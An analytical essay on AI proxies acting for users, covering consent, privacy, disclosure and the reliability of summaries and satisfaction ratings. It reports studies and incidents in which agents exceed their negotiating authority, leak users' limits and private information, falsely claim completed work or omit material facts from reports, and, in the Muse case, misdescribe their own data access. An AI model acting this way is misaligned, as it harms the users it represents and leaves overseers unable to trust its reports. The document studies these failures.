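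Mateescu also requires that users be able to work out what an agent did and under what authority, and that they keep the skills they need to supervise it. Biobanks don't require donors to follow each study or know how to conduct one. The stricter standard seems reasonable for proxies because Ana may be answerable for what her proxy tells a buyer, while a donor isn't answerable for a researcher's claims. If neither she nor anyone acting for her can find out what the proxy said, she can't contest it.

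### When a message falls outside what the user agreed to

Broad consent has limits even when nobody has written them down. In *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007), Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill describe consent as waiving particular requirements. A patient who consents to surgery waives the rule against cutting her, but not the rule against stealing from her.

They also point out that consent, like desire, applies to an act under a particular description. Ruth agreed to let her proxy negotiate her rent, but not to let it lie about her health, and the proxy did both in one message.

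However, Ruth's consent must cover more than the messages she had already imagined, or there would be little point in having a proxy. In *The Scope of Consent* (2021), the philosopher Tom Dougherty concludes that which acts a person has permitted depends on certain evidence about how to interpret her consent properly. The scope isn't simply whatever she intended to permit, because other people can't respect an intention they have no way of knowing about.

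Robb's settings are clearer evidence of what he agreed to in some cases than in others. He entered his address as the pickup location, which is some evidence that he expected buyers to receive it. The price he listed for the keyboard didn't clearly rule out a lower offer, but the minimum he set for another item did. Permission to answer buyers could not reasonably cover telling one of them that he was at home.

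Providers influence the evidence of what users consented to because they write the prompts users answer. A company that offers a vague choice shouldn't get to interpret the answer as broadly as possible, especially when its proxy could easily ask what the user meant. The legal test of actual authority is related, but it doesn't suit software well.

Some messages are hard to classify. If Ana tells her proxy to be friendly, it may mention her children to a buyer who mentions his. A friend might do the same without wronging her. But the proxy may know far more about her children than the friend would, and she may have told it about them for a different purpose. She agreed to let it use her information, but that doesn't settle whom it may tell, and a guess that she would have agreed if asked isn't consent.

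### What people would let a proxy reveal

People may let a person share something without letting that person's proxy share it. *It's My Agent, Not Me* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in August 2025 with 169 people in the United States. Each considered ten of sixty everyday scenarios in which someone shared private information in a way that broke ordinary privacy norms.

The researchers prepared nine versions of each scenario's message, combining three levels of detail with three levels of identification. In one scenario, someone told a mutual friend about the new routine of a woman who had survived partner violence. In the vaguest version, she was only "a friend of mine" who was settling into healthier habits. The most revealing version included her name, where she jogged in the morning and the name of the place where she attended a support meeting.

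Participants judged the messages from the perspective of the sender, the recipient or the person whose information was in them. Some read that the sender would share the information personally, and others read that the sender's AI assistant would share it automatically. They marked each version as acceptable or unacceptable.

Having an AI assistant send messages had no significant overall effect on what people accepted, but it made them less tolerant of identifying details. When senders shared their own information, recipients accepted fully identifying messages 28 to 30 percentage points less often if an AI assistant sent them. When the information was about someone else, the drop was 13 to 15 points, but recipients were 14 to 16 points more willing to accept detailed messages from an AI if that person was anonymous.

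Senders also became more cautious. When an AI assistant was to send their own information, their acceptance of fully identifying messages with low or moderate detail was about 24 points lower. So a user who would happily tell a friend something under her own name may not want her proxy to do it.

A provider couldn't easily predict these limits from a user's earlier choices. On average, the same person's answers differed between two scenarios for 36% of the versions. Two people in the same role and scenario disagreed about 41% of them. Guo and colleagues conclude that proxies shouldn't rely only on profiles or past behavior to decide what to reveal.

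Their method may make people's limits look easier to apply than they would be in practice. Participants read all nine versions, with the details and identifiers highlighted, before choosing. A user who never sees the messages must state her limits in advance, perhaps by telling the proxy not to name her friend. She may not realize that a message can identify her friend without naming her. The scenarios were also imaginary, and the researchers chose ones that broke privacy norms, so the percentages don't describe ordinary conversations.

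### How often agents exceed their mandate

Even clear limits don't help if the proxy ignores them. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) introduced SovereignNegotiation-Bench, a set of simulated negotiations that tests whether AI agents stay within their instructions. Its 1,764 scenarios combine each of 252 situations, including refunds, hospital bills, rent and private sales, with seven tactics used by the other side.

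Each agent has a mandate with two thresholds. Ana's agent might accept $230 or more without asking, ask her about offers from $200 up to $230, and reject anything lower. If it accepted $215 without asking, it would commit an authority breach by acting without the approval it needed. Sharing a protected document without permission is also an authority breach. If the agent accepted $190, it would commit what Liu calls a loyalty breach, by agreeing to terms worse than Ana's limit.

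The simulated user always approves an offer that meets the limit, so an agent that accepts $215 without asking gets a price she would have approved. This satisfies her preference about the price, but the agent hasn't obtained the consent she required. A benchmark that checked only prices would miss this breach.

Liu tested 17 models that their developers had released for others to run, using 1,435 of the scenarios. Depending on the model, agents exceeded their authority in 2% to 23% of negotiations, accepted agreements below the user's limit in 1% to 26%, and revealed that limit to the other side in 2% to 80%. Of the 13,755 agreements they reached, 48% involved at least one breach of loyalty, authority or confidentiality. The figure was 18% even for the model with the best overall results.

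A user who saw only the agreements would miss many of these failures. In one negotiation with an internet company, an agent asked for a $165 credit but also mentioned that its client would take $145. The company settled at $145, which was within the client's limit, so a summary could accurately report the deal as a success.

The benchmark also tests a limited form of withdrawing consent. In 30% of the situations, the user tightened the limit partway through. Of the agreements agents reached after that, 13% satisfied the old limit but not the new one. A user who changes her mind therefore can't assume that her proxy will follow the new limit.

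A simple program that followed fixed rules reached the right outcome without any of these breaches in 92% of scenarios, compared with 75% for the best model. The program's author knew something about how the scenarios were constructed, so its score shows what is possible on this task rather than what a product could achieve.

For one model, Liu added code that checked binding actions before they took effect. This removed nearly all the unauthorized agreements but didn't stop the agent from revealing information, because the code didn't inspect messages. A provider can enforce a minimum price fairly easily by comparing two numbers, but instructions like "don't embarrass me" or "don't make me sound desperate" are much harder to enforce.

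The results don't show how often commercial proxies exceed their mandates. Liu didn't test models available only through a company's service, turned off or reduced reasoning in the models tested, and used scripted opponents. The reported scores also don't count false claims made to the other side, so an agent could invent a heart operation, as Ruth's did, without losing points.

### What recipients say they would accept

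Recipients often haven't agreed to anything. They get a proxy's messages whether or not they want them, while the user chooses the proxy, adjusts its settings and can switch it off.

*Delegation Asymmetry in Agentic Recommender Systems* reports a survey about a proposed AI agent that would message users' matches for them on the dating platform Fledge.Love. The platform invited active users to take part between November 12 and December 15, 2025, and 2,617 responded. They saw pictures of the feature and answered four questions about having an agent of their own and three about dealing with other people's agents.

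The two most important questions were how people would feel if their agent talked to a potential partner while they were away, and how they would feel if someone else's agent responded to them. For the first, they could say they wanted to try it, might try it, or didn't want an agent responding for them. For the second, they could say they would engage, might engage, would react negatively, or found it weird and wanted only a real person.

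The researchers used a statistical model that places people and answers on one scale of openness to agents. Zero is the average, and 1 is one standard deviation. The probability that someone with openness θ gives at least a particular favorable answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where b is the threshold for that answer and a measures how sharply the question separates more open people from less open ones. When a person's openness equals the threshold, the probability is 50%.

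The threshold for at least "might try" their own agent was −0.38, and the threshold for at least "might engage" with someone else's was 0.32, about 0.7 standard deviations higher. With the model's values of a (4.20 and 2.82, respectively), a person of average openness has about an 83% chance of being willing to consider sending an agent and about a 29% chance of being willing to consider engaging with one.

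The imbalance also appears without the model. Of the respondents, 40.7% were more favorable to sending an agent than to receiving one, and only 2.1% were more favorable to receiving one. The largest group among the rest, 36.1% of all respondents, rejected both, and only 11% fully favored both.

The researchers then estimated how often both sides would take part if users contacted each other at random. If only the most favorable answers count as a yes, the average probability is 38% for sending an agent and 11.6% for engaging with one. Multiplying them gives 0.38 × 0.116 = 0.044, or about 4% of pairings. If each "might" counts as half a yes, the result is 0.50 × 0.256 = 0.128, or about 13%.

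In many of the other 87% to 96% of pairings, nobody would send an agent, so there would be no unwanted message. Out of 100 random pairings, the stricter count implies 38 contacts, about 4 of which would lead to engagement. The looser count implies 50 contacts, 13 of which would lead to engagement. On either count, most of the agents' messages would go to people who wouldn't engage with them.

A company therefore can't show that proxies satisfy people's preferences overall just by showing that users like having them. *Delegation Asymmetry in Agentic Recommender Systems* classifies about a quarter of respondents as asymmetric delegators. Nearly all of this group were at least open to trying an agent of their own, but only 10% would fully engage with someone else's. If everyone in the group got the agent they wanted, many of them would also have to deal with other people's agents when they didn't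 want to.

We can't tell from the survey whether proxies frustrate more preferences than they satisfy, because it didn't measure how strongly people felt. Ignoring a message from an agent may take very little effort, while some senders might care a great deal about meeting someone. But senders presumably want replies, so a proxy that mostly reaches unwilling people would fail many of its users too.

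If agents wrote only to the quarter of users most open to them, the estimated engagement rate would rise from 12% to 39% on the stricter count, or from 26% to 64% on the looser one. Letting people send an agent only if they would accept one themselves would exclude 65% of likely senders and cut successful contacts by more than half, without making recipients any more likely to engage.

The survey recorded what people said about an imagined feature, and they might behave differently with a real one. Respondents chose to take part, all used the same platform, and 2,385 of the 2,617 answered in Russian. The two main questions were also worded differently, which could explain some of the gap. The platform designed the survey, and two of the paper's four authors list Fleamily, Inc. as their employer or affiliation, though the paper doesn't explain how the company is connected to Fledge.Love. These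 serious limits make the exact percentages unreliable guides to other places, but wording alone is unlikely to explain a 19-to-1 imbalance.

Another question asked how people would feel if their agent chatted with another agent to find common interests before they joined. One favorable answer was that this would be funny and they would watch the conversation. Some people who seem comfortable with proxies talking to each other may therefore be assuming they could see what was said.

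### Whether disclosure repairs the recipient's consent

Usman thought he was chatting with Robb, so his replies to Muse aren't evidence that he accepts proxies.

Whether the deception undermines a recipient's consent depends partly on how much the sender's identity matters to them. In *Sex, Lies, and Consent* (2013), Dougherty argues that people don't validly consent to sex if someone has deceived them about a deal breaker, meaning something that would have made them refuse. Much less is at stake when a proxy sells someone a keyboard, and many buyers wouldn't mind dealing with software. But someone on a dating app who says she wants only a real person has identified a deal breaker. If she spends weeks confiding in a proxy, her willingness to continue doesn't excuse the deception.

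*Delegation Asymmetry in Agentic Recommender Systems* argues that platforms should have to disclose when an agent is writing. It cites interviews by Lennart Ante in which people who had received AI-assisted dating messages described a feeling of "digital betrayal". It also proposes a setting that lets people choose whether to accept agents, and from whom. This would be better than a notice on each message for people who know they don't want agents.

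Disclosure fixes one problem with the recipient's consent. If Ana's proxy begins by telling a buyer that it is an AI answering for her, he can ask to speak to her, look for another bicycle or carry on. If he carries on, he has agreed to talk to a proxy. But the notice has to come early enough to affect his choice. Robb's buyer would have gained little from learning about Muse after he had waited outside the building.

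Telling recipients that an AI is writing to them doesn't make the rest of what it writes acceptable. Ruth's landlord could know that an AI had written to him and still believe the false story about her heart. He might agree to negotiate with a proxy without agreeing to let it lie to him. A notice may also give people little real choice. A tenant who can reach her landlord only through his proxy may use it because she needs the heating fixed.

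A proxy's messages can discuss people who were never asked for consent. If a user's proxy tells a friend about a woman's therapy, telling the friend that an AI wrote the message does not obtain the woman's consent, and she may never learn that the conversation took place.

Honest disclosure would also deny some senders what they wanted from a proxy, as it would if Tess wanted Miriam to think that she had written the apology herself. Zhu and Molnar's readers judged senders harshly when they knew the senders had used AI, so Tess might have a strong reason to stay silent. A provider that promises both convincing personal messages and honest disclosure can't always deliver both.

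When recipients have proxies too, it isn't clear whom to tell. Suppose Tess's proxy had opened by saying that it was an AI and that Tess hadn't seen the apology. Miriam's proxy would have received that information, but Miriam got only a summary: "She would like to talk again." She still wouldn't have known that the apology came from software, so she couldn't have agreed to that or refused it.

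## What a proxy's summary leaves out or gets wrong

Miriam's summary, "She would like to talk again," was true, but she came away believing that Tess was sorry. Every summary leaves things out, because one as long as the record would save no time. An omission is a problem when knowing what was left out would have changed the user's judgment of the conversation.

### Two conversations with the same summary

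Leila wants a secondhand armchair listed at $80 and leaves the purchase to her proxy. That evening she reads its summary: "Agreed on $65, friendly exchange."

In one version of the conversation, the proxy asked about a stain on the seat and offered $60 because of it. The seller suggested $65, they agreed on a Saturday pickup, and both said thank you.

In another version, the proxy wrote that Leila was pregnant, hadn't told her employer yet and was trying to save money before her leave. All of this was true, and the proxy knew it from her email. The seller congratulated her and lowered the price to $65.

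The summary fits both conversations, and the second may even have been friendlier. Leila would be pleased with the first and appalled by the second, but she can't tell from the summary which one took place.

Many different records can lead to the same summary. The two conversations here have identical summaries, so Leila would draw the same conclusion from either one. If she decides that all is well, she is right about the first conversation and wrong about the second.

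Some records must share a summary because there are far more possible conversations than five-word texts. This is harmless when the conversations differ only in ways the user doesn't care about. Let a(r) be 1 if Leila, after reading record r, would accept what the proxy did, and 0 otherwise. A summary is good enough for her if every record that could have produced it has the same value of a. Her summary isn't good enough, because a(r₁) = 1 and a(r₂) = 0. Adding the sentence "I told the seller you are pregnant" would distinguish the two conversations, if the proxy always included it when it was true.

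Leila can still estimate the chance that something went wrong. Suppose she would object to one in ten of her proxy's conversations, and the proxy describes all the acceptable ones and 80% of the objectionable ones as a "friendly exchange". Out of 100 conversations, 90 acceptable and 8 objectionable ones get that description, so the chance that a "friendly exchange" was objectionable is 8 in 98, or about 8%. The chance was 10% before she read the summary, so she has learned very little from it.

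If the proxy used the phrase for only 5% of the objectionable conversations, the chance would fall to about 0.6%. Leila would read the same words in both cases. To judge how far to trust the phrase, she needs to know how often the proxy uses it for conversations she would object to. Only someone who compares summaries with records can find that out.

### False statements, omissions and tone

A summary can omit a material fact or state something false, and these faults call for different repairs. The summary Leila got from her proxy contained nothing false, but it omitted its disclosure of her pregnancy. If the proxy had added, "I didn't share any personal details," it would have made a false statement, which the record contradicts.

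A summary can also mention the material fact in words that make it sound harmless. Suppose the proxy had threatened to report the seller's account to the website unless she took $65. If the summary says "She needed a little persuading," it refers to the threat, but Leila will probably picture a polite second message. Calling it a threat would fix the summary, whereas an omission needs an extra sentence and a false statement needs a correction.

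The summary Ruth received had two of these faults. It said the proxy had "made a personal appeal" to her landlord, which left out the lie about her heart and made the rest sound honorable.

Users have a better chance of catching a false statement than an omission or a vague phrase, because a false statement may contradict something they learn elsewhere. If the seller asks for $75 when Leila arrives, she will know the summary was wrong about the price. With an omission, she has no claim to check. A vague phrase like "a little persuading" might prompt her to ask what the proxy had said, but she would then have to rely on the proxy's answer.

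### What an agent must tell the person it acts for

In agency law, as Cheong and colleagues describe section 8.11 of the Restatement, an agent must pass on a fact if she knows, or has reason to know, that the principal would want to hear it. Leila would want to know that a stranger has learned about her pregnancy. A human agent who reported only the price and the friendliness would have failed her, even though the report was true.

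This standard is demanding because it depends on what a particular person wants. Another buyer might tell everyone she meets that she is pregnant and find the extra sentence pointless. So somebody has to decide what is material to this user, and it isn't obvious who should.

The proxy that decided what to tell the seller usually also decides what goes in the summary. If it had considered the pregnancy sensitive, it probably would not have mentioned it to the seller. Because it treated the pregnancy as an ordinary detail, it may well leave it out of the summary. The user most needs to hear about the proxy's bad judgments, but the proxy is least likely to report these because it is least likely to recognize them.

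Leila could tell the proxy in advance to report any mention of her health, but such instructions help only with things she has thought of. She might not have imagined that the proxy would bring up her employer or threaten anyone. Her limits may also change with the situation, as they did for participants in the survey of what people would let an assistant reveal.

The provider could instead set one list of what every summary must report: promises, threats, personal information and factual claims about the user. Some users would find these summaries tedious, and the provider has a commercial reason to prefer summaries that make its product look good. Even so, a long list that users can shorten seems better than a short one that they must extend, because Leila can recognize an item she doesn't need but can't notice that one is missing.

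Even a good list wouldn't be enough if the proxy couldn't report its own actions accurately. Cheong and colleagues argue that the duty to inform assumes the agent knows what it has done, which AI agents often don't. In a case documented by Shapira and colleagues, an agent told a researcher that it had deleted certain names from its memory, and told another user that the record was gone. It had removed the names from a stored file, but they were still in the text of its current session. Cheong and colleagues say the agent failed to distinguish the two kinds of storage, so they don't regard this as deliberate deception.

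In some research, models' explanations of their own reasoning left out what had influenced the answer. If Leila asks why the proxy mentioned her pregnancy, it may give a plausible reason that had little to do with why it did so.

Omissions can benefit the provider too. In the tests where models recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents, they also concealed the sponsorship. According to Cheong and colleagues, they did this through omission and framing rather than explicit lies.

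### How accurately agents report their own work

In 2026 several groups of researchers compared the agent's final report with a complete record of its actions, which Leila can't do.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave 12 models sets of files to review. The models included Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6. The five jobs included planning a software team's work from its backlog, vetting mathematical proofs and checking a billing service for security problems. Each model did each job 20 times, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused three. The files were short enough for every model to take in at once, and the instructions asked each model to explain what its review had covered.

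The researchers counted a file as opened if even one line unique to it had reached the model. By this lenient measure, agents left at least one file unopened in 774 of 1,140 reviews (67.9%). They disclosed the gap in 152 of those reviews, didn't mention it in 213, and falsely claimed a complete review in 409, so 80.4% of the incomplete reviews had misleading reports. The researchers counted opened files directly from the records, but used another AI model to sort the reports into these groups.

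Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.6 both misled the reader in about three-quarters of their incomplete reviews, but in different ways. Fable 5 made a false claim in 39 cases and failed to mention that the review was incomplete in one. Grok 4.6 made a false claim in eight cases and failed to mention the gap in 54, so checking its reports only for false statements would have missed most of the misleading ones.

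Smyth and colleagues had planted defects for the agents to find. Agents that left files unopened and falsely claimed a complete review missed them about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied AI agents that talk to simulated customers. The main data came from 9,876 customer-service conversations about flights, shopping and phone service, with agents from eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. At the end of each conversation, a program checked whether the company's database was in the right state. Advani uses the term "false success" for cases where an agent told a customer, for example, "your refund has been processed" when it hadn't been.

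Agents failed in 1,730 conversations and falsely claimed success in 616 (36%) of them. They admitted failure in 753, and the rest were ambiguous. The share of failures that a model falsely claimed as successes ranged from 13% for the best model to 79% for the worst. Advani sorted the closing messages by searching for certain phrases, and people who checked 200 of the messages agreed with the result 91.5% of the time.

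But a customer doesn't know whether her conversation was one of the failures, so she wants to know how often a claim of success is false. If the agents also claimed success in all 8,146 conversations that went well, 616 of 8,762 claims were false, or about 7%. Most customers who believed the agent would have been right, but the others couldn't have learned from its message that they were wrong.

False successes made up 3% of failures in the phone-service tasks, compared with 45% in the airline tasks and 47% in the shop tasks. The simulated customer in the phone-service tasks could check the state of things independently. Advani suggests that this kept the agents' reports accurate, but can't confirm it from a single setting.

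Advani found a higher rate in a second set of tasks, which involved personal apps for email, calendars, payments and shopping. Of the 1,879 failed attempts in which the agent recorded its own verdict, it recorded success in 75.8%. These agents ran on older models such as GPT-4o, so the figure is weak evidence about current ones.

Advani also gave other AI models the customer-service conversations and asked them to judge whether the agent had completed the task. None scored above 0.65 at telling false successes from real ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Confident closing messages tended to lead them to judge the task complete, even though they could read the rest of the conversation.

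In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested how models report on a task without having them do it. They wrote 100 situations in which a tool had already failed, for example because an attachment was missing or a web page wouldn't load. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, saw the user's request and the error and then wrote a reply. People scored all 3,600 replies.

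With ordinary instructions, 22.8% of the replies claimed a success that hadn't happened, and 28.3% contained invented details, such as the contents of a file the model had never seen. Telling the models to be open about failures reduced these rates to 9.3% and 14.3%. Making them fill in four fields (status, evidence, limitation and next action) reduced both to 0.8%. The share of useful replies also rose, from 74.9% to 98.8%.

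That is encouraging, because a provider could easily require such fields in a proxy's summaries. But every task in the test had failed, so the test can't show whether the form would also make models deny real successes. Among the first three models tested, 85% of replies falsely claimed success when the user insisted on one of a fixed set of answers, compared with almost none when the request was neutral. A provider that allows its proxy to report only "deal" or "no deal" might create the same pressure, although nobody has tested this.

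Evidence from everyday use is harder to interpret. Smyth and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Tang and colleagues of 20,574 sessions in which people worked with coding agents. Of the episodes in which an agent's behavior departed from what its user wanted, 22.58% were inaccurate self-reports. The share of all sessions with an inaccurate self-report could be much lower. If 1,000 sessions had contained one episode each, for example, about 226 sessions would have included an inaccurate self-report, or roughly 1% of the total.

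### Whether the results apply to conversations

Most of these agents worked on files or used software tools. Even Advani's customer-service agents reported to the customer they were talking to, whereas a proxy reports to someone who wasn't part of the conversation. The results would apply to proxies only if several assumptions held.

The proxy would have to misreport in a different direction. Agents in these studies mostly claimed work they hadn't done, but Leila's proxy left out something it had done. Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, define the failure they study in a way that makes this difference clear. They give an agent's actions a score of 1 if they completed the task as required and 0 if they didn't, and its report a score of 1 if it claims completion and 0 if it doesn't. The report is unfaithful when

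score of the actions < score of the report.

Leila asked for the armchair and the proxy bought it, so both scores are 1 and the report counts as faithful. A report would count as unfaithful if the proxy claimed a purchase it never made, or secretly used a different source from the one its user asked for. Disclosing Leila's pregnancy wouldn't make the report unfaithful unless she had made secrecy part of the task.

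Work by Cao and colleagues, which Advani cites, comes closer to this kind of case. They found that 27% to 78% of the customer-service tasks that agents had officially completed involved a violation of procedure, such as skipping a required check or fabricating a communication. A summary that reported only the success, like the one Ruth got when her rent went down, would have been accurate about the outcome but left out the violation.

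The reason agents misreport also matters. Smyth and colleagues discuss evidence that training can lead models to aim for the appearance of success, because that earns a good score. If that is the cause, proxies may face the same pressure, since a user who sees only the summary can reward the proxy only for how the summary looks. But if the errors mostly come from having to keep track of many files, a proxy should do better with a sale that takes ten messages. Tests by Zhu and colleagues suggest that agents can misreport short tasks too, because the models they tested did so with the error message right in front of them.

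Finally, the same proxy would have to hold the conversation and write the summary. A provider could instead have a separate model write it from the record, and that model would have no work of its own to defend. The risk is greater when one agent passes on another's account. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic acknowledging that Claude Opus 5 can relay claims from the agents working under it without checking them. Miriam's proxy did something similar. It could accurately report what Tess's proxy had written and still leave Miriam with a false belief about Tess.

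These differences make the percentages poor estimates of how often a proxy's summary is wrong. The studies still give users a reason not to treat a confident summary as proof, particularly when they cannot check the result.

### When Muse explained what it had read

Users sometimes ask an agent directly what it has accessed. Jason Aten, a writer for the business magazine Inc., had installed Meta's agent Muse on his iPhone and on a Mac he uses for testing. On September 19, 2026, eleven days after Muse's launch, it sent him a column idea based on his texts with his podcast co-host about the new iPhones. In Aten's account, quoted in TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission*, Muse also mentioned a message from his editor about a column due on Monday.

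Aten asked Muse how it knew. According to Tom's Hardware's *Meta's Muse AI agent accused of accessing sensitive user data*, Muse replied that its Mac app could see incoming notifications and had passed them to his phone, and that it had no access to his chat history. Aten then checked the Mac and found that Muse had been syncing his Messages database and had reached row 187,462.

Much of this story rests on Aten's word, including what the notification contained, what he found on the Mac and that he had never allowed Muse to read his messages. Meta disputes the last point. Centrum.cz's *Meta slibovala ochranu soukromí, její AI agent četl tisíce soukromých zpráv* reports that Meta spokesman Andy Stone said Muse can read messages only if the user turns on a messages connector and gives it full disk access in the Mac's settings. Aten says full disk access was off. No independent expert has examined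 the computer, so he may have granted permission and forgotten, or the software may have been faulty. The row number doesn't settle this because it doesn't show how the sync began.

Muse's explanation was wrong regardless of who is right about the permission. David Singleton of Meta Superintelligence Labs acknowledged that the agent had described its own access incorrectly, so we don't have to rely on Aten's word for this. TechRadar wrote that Muse had lied. Like the agent that said it had deleted the names, Muse may not have intended to deceive, but the effect on the user could be the same as if it had. If Aten had turned on the connector by accident, the false explanation would have given him a reason to leave it on.

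He found the mistake because the evidence was on his own computer. A user whose proxy keeps its records on the provider's servers couldn't have done the same.

Agents can also appear to have read things they haven't. *This seems like an extreme privacy violation* (Ma, 2026) describes internal posts by Meta employees, seen by Reuters. One employee was asking Muse about the weather and tides for fishing when it gave him the balances of two bank accounts, down to the cent. Others got unprompted messages about a coffee table and about a child's data. A member of Meta's Superintelligence team said Muse seemed to be making such things up because of built-in prompts meant to keep users engaged between sessions. Ma reports that the random messages were confirmed to be made up.

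Another employee received a reminder to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. She said she hadn't given Muse access to other apps. Meta's spokesperson said Android users can choose to let apps read their notifications, but one of the employee's colleagues had found that permission switched on by default. Meta also said that employees test versions of Muse that differ from the public one.

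Muse told Aten that it hadn't read his messages when, by his account, it had. Conversely, it gave the employee bank details that seemed to come from his accounts but that it had apparently made up. Neither user could tell from the message alone what Muse had accessed.

Some agents give users even less information. Instinct is an invite-only assistant that makes reservations, shops and manages inboxes for people who text or call it. NDTV Profit's *What Is Instinct?* (2026) explains that it has no app of its own. On November 2, its founder, Noah Shinn, announced that Instinct had been unable to reply to WhatsApp users for part of the morning because of a payment problem with a supplier. He said that their messages had still arrived. A WhatsApp user waiting to hear about a purchase during that time could not have told from the silence whether Instinct had completed it, failed or not yet started.

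## What satisfaction ratings show when the record is hidden

Companies often judge a service by asking users how satisfied they are. Suppose Leila reads "Agreed on $65, friendly exchange" and gives her proxy five stars. She would have given it five stars even if the proxy had told the seller she was pregnant, because the same summary fits both conversations.

Her rating has some value, because she knows what she paid and will soon know whether the armchair is comfortable. But she can't have been rating what the proxy said about her, because she didn't know what it said.

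### When preferences are evidence of wellbeing

Economists often measure how well off people are by whether they get what they prefer, and treat what people will pay for something as a sign of how much they prefer it. Hausman (2012) argues in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare* that wellbeing doesn't consist in getting what you prefer, even if your preferences are informed and rational.

Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, point out that people sometimes prefer things for other people's sake, and that false beliefs can lead them to prefer what is worse for themselves. They still think economists can use preferences as reliable evidence of what is good for people, if those people are concerned with their own interests and are reasonably good judges of them.

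Hersch, in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, breaks this view into three conditions. People must have true beliefs about their options, be competent to judge what is good for them, and be choosing for their own good. The thirsty person who drank from a river without knowing it was polluted had a false belief about her options. Someone who gives her sandwich to a starving stranger knows she will stay hungry but isn't choosing for her own good. Neither choice is good evidence of what makes the chooser's life go better.

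A rating can mislead for the same reasons a choice can, though it isn't quite a choice. Leila is competent to decide whether strangers should know about her pregnancy, but that doesn't make her rating reliable, because she has a false picture of the conversation. A rating also might not be a judgment of the user's own good at all. Another user might give five stars just to close the pop-up, or Tess might do so because Miriam seems happier.

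To tell when people are good judges of their own interests, we need some idea of what those interests are. Hausman thinks platitudes are enough, such as that enjoyment makes a life better and illness makes it worse. Hersch objects that platitudes support other measures just as well, including life satisfaction surveys and life expectancy. When these measures conflict with people's preferences, we can't use the platitudes to decide which to trust. Sarch (2015) argues that more work is needed to show that self-interested preferences are reliable enough, or that they are the best available evidence of wellbeing.

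These objections apply even to users who have read everything the proxy said. Suppose a provider finds that people rate its family-message proxy highly but feel lonelier after a year of using it. The provider would need some reason beyond the ratings themselves to trust them over the loneliness.

### How much an approval is worth

The value of an approval as evidence depends on how often users also approve conversations they would object to if they knew what was said. The following invented figures show how large the effect can be.

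A conversation is acceptable here if the user would accept what her proxy said after reading and understanding the whole record. Suppose 80% of conversations are acceptable, and users who see only a summary approve of 95% of the acceptable conversations and 90% of the unacceptable ones. Users who see the record also approve of 95% of the acceptable conversations, but only 20% of the unacceptable ones. They still approve of that 20% because people skim and sometimes defend choices they never made, an effect called choice blindness.

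If a user approves after seeing only a summary, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that the conversation was acceptable:

P(acceptable | approval) = (0.95 × 0.80) / (0.95 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 0.76 / 0.94 ≈ 0.81

If she approves after reading the record, the probability is

(0.95 × 0.80) / (0.95 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.20) = 0.76 / 0.80 = 0.95

The table shows the same calculation for 100 conversations.

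| What users see | Acceptable ones approved | Unacceptable ones approved | Total approved | Share of approved that are acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 76 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 94 | 81% |
| Record | 76 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 80 | 95% |

Before any ratings, a conversation had an 80% chance of being acceptable. An approval based on a summary raises that chance by only about one percentage point. Users approve of acceptable conversations equally often in both rows, so the difference between the rows comes entirely from how often they approve of unacceptable ones.

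If a more informative summary led users to approve of only half the unacceptable conversations, an approval would raise the probability that a conversation was acceptable to 0.76 / 0.86, or about 88%.

The example also shows why a provider might like ratings based on summaries. The conversations are identical in both rows, but the approval rate is 94% when users see a summary and 80% when they see the record. If the proxy got much worse and only half its conversations were acceptable, approval would fall to 92.5% among users who see summaries and 57.5% among users who see records. A manager who watched only the summary ratings might not notice the decline.

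Collecting more ratings wouldn't show how many conversations were acceptable. If users approve of 95% of acceptable conversations, an overall approval rate of 94% could mean that 80% of conversations were acceptable and users approved of 90% of the others, or that only 50% were acceptable and users approved of 93% of the others. To find out which, somebody would have to compare a sample of ratings with the records.

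### A market run by AI agents

In one experiment, some people's agents got them worse deals, but those people's ratings hardly changed. *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, set up for its employees in San Francisco. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 volunteers about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agents should behave. Each volunteer had $100 to spend.

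For a week, the agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the company's Slack without consulting their users. The researchers ran four versions of the market at the same time, but the employees would exchange goods according to only one. In that version, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

The researchers also secretly varied which model ran each agent. In two of the markets, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead. Employees could read two of the markets on Slack, one of each kind, but the researchers didn't tell them how the two differed or which one was real.

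People represented by Haiku did worse than those represented by Opus, completing about two fewer deals on average. The researchers compared prices for the same item across markets and estimated that an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Anthropic cautions that the estimates could be too high if Opus agents were also better at finding good opportunities.

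Employees saw their results from all four markets in a survey afterwards. On a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), fairness ratings averaged 4.05 for deals made by Opus agents and 4.06 for those made by Haiku agents. Satisfaction was about 0.2 points higher with Opus on a seven-point scale, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 their Haiku results.

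The rankings are weak evidence for Anthropic's conclusion that people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice their disadvantage, though the conclusion may be right. If people were equally likely to rank either model higher, a split at least as uneven as 17 to 11 among 28 people would occur about 34% of the time (sign test, p ≈ 0.34). So the rankings don't show that people preferred the results they got from Opus.

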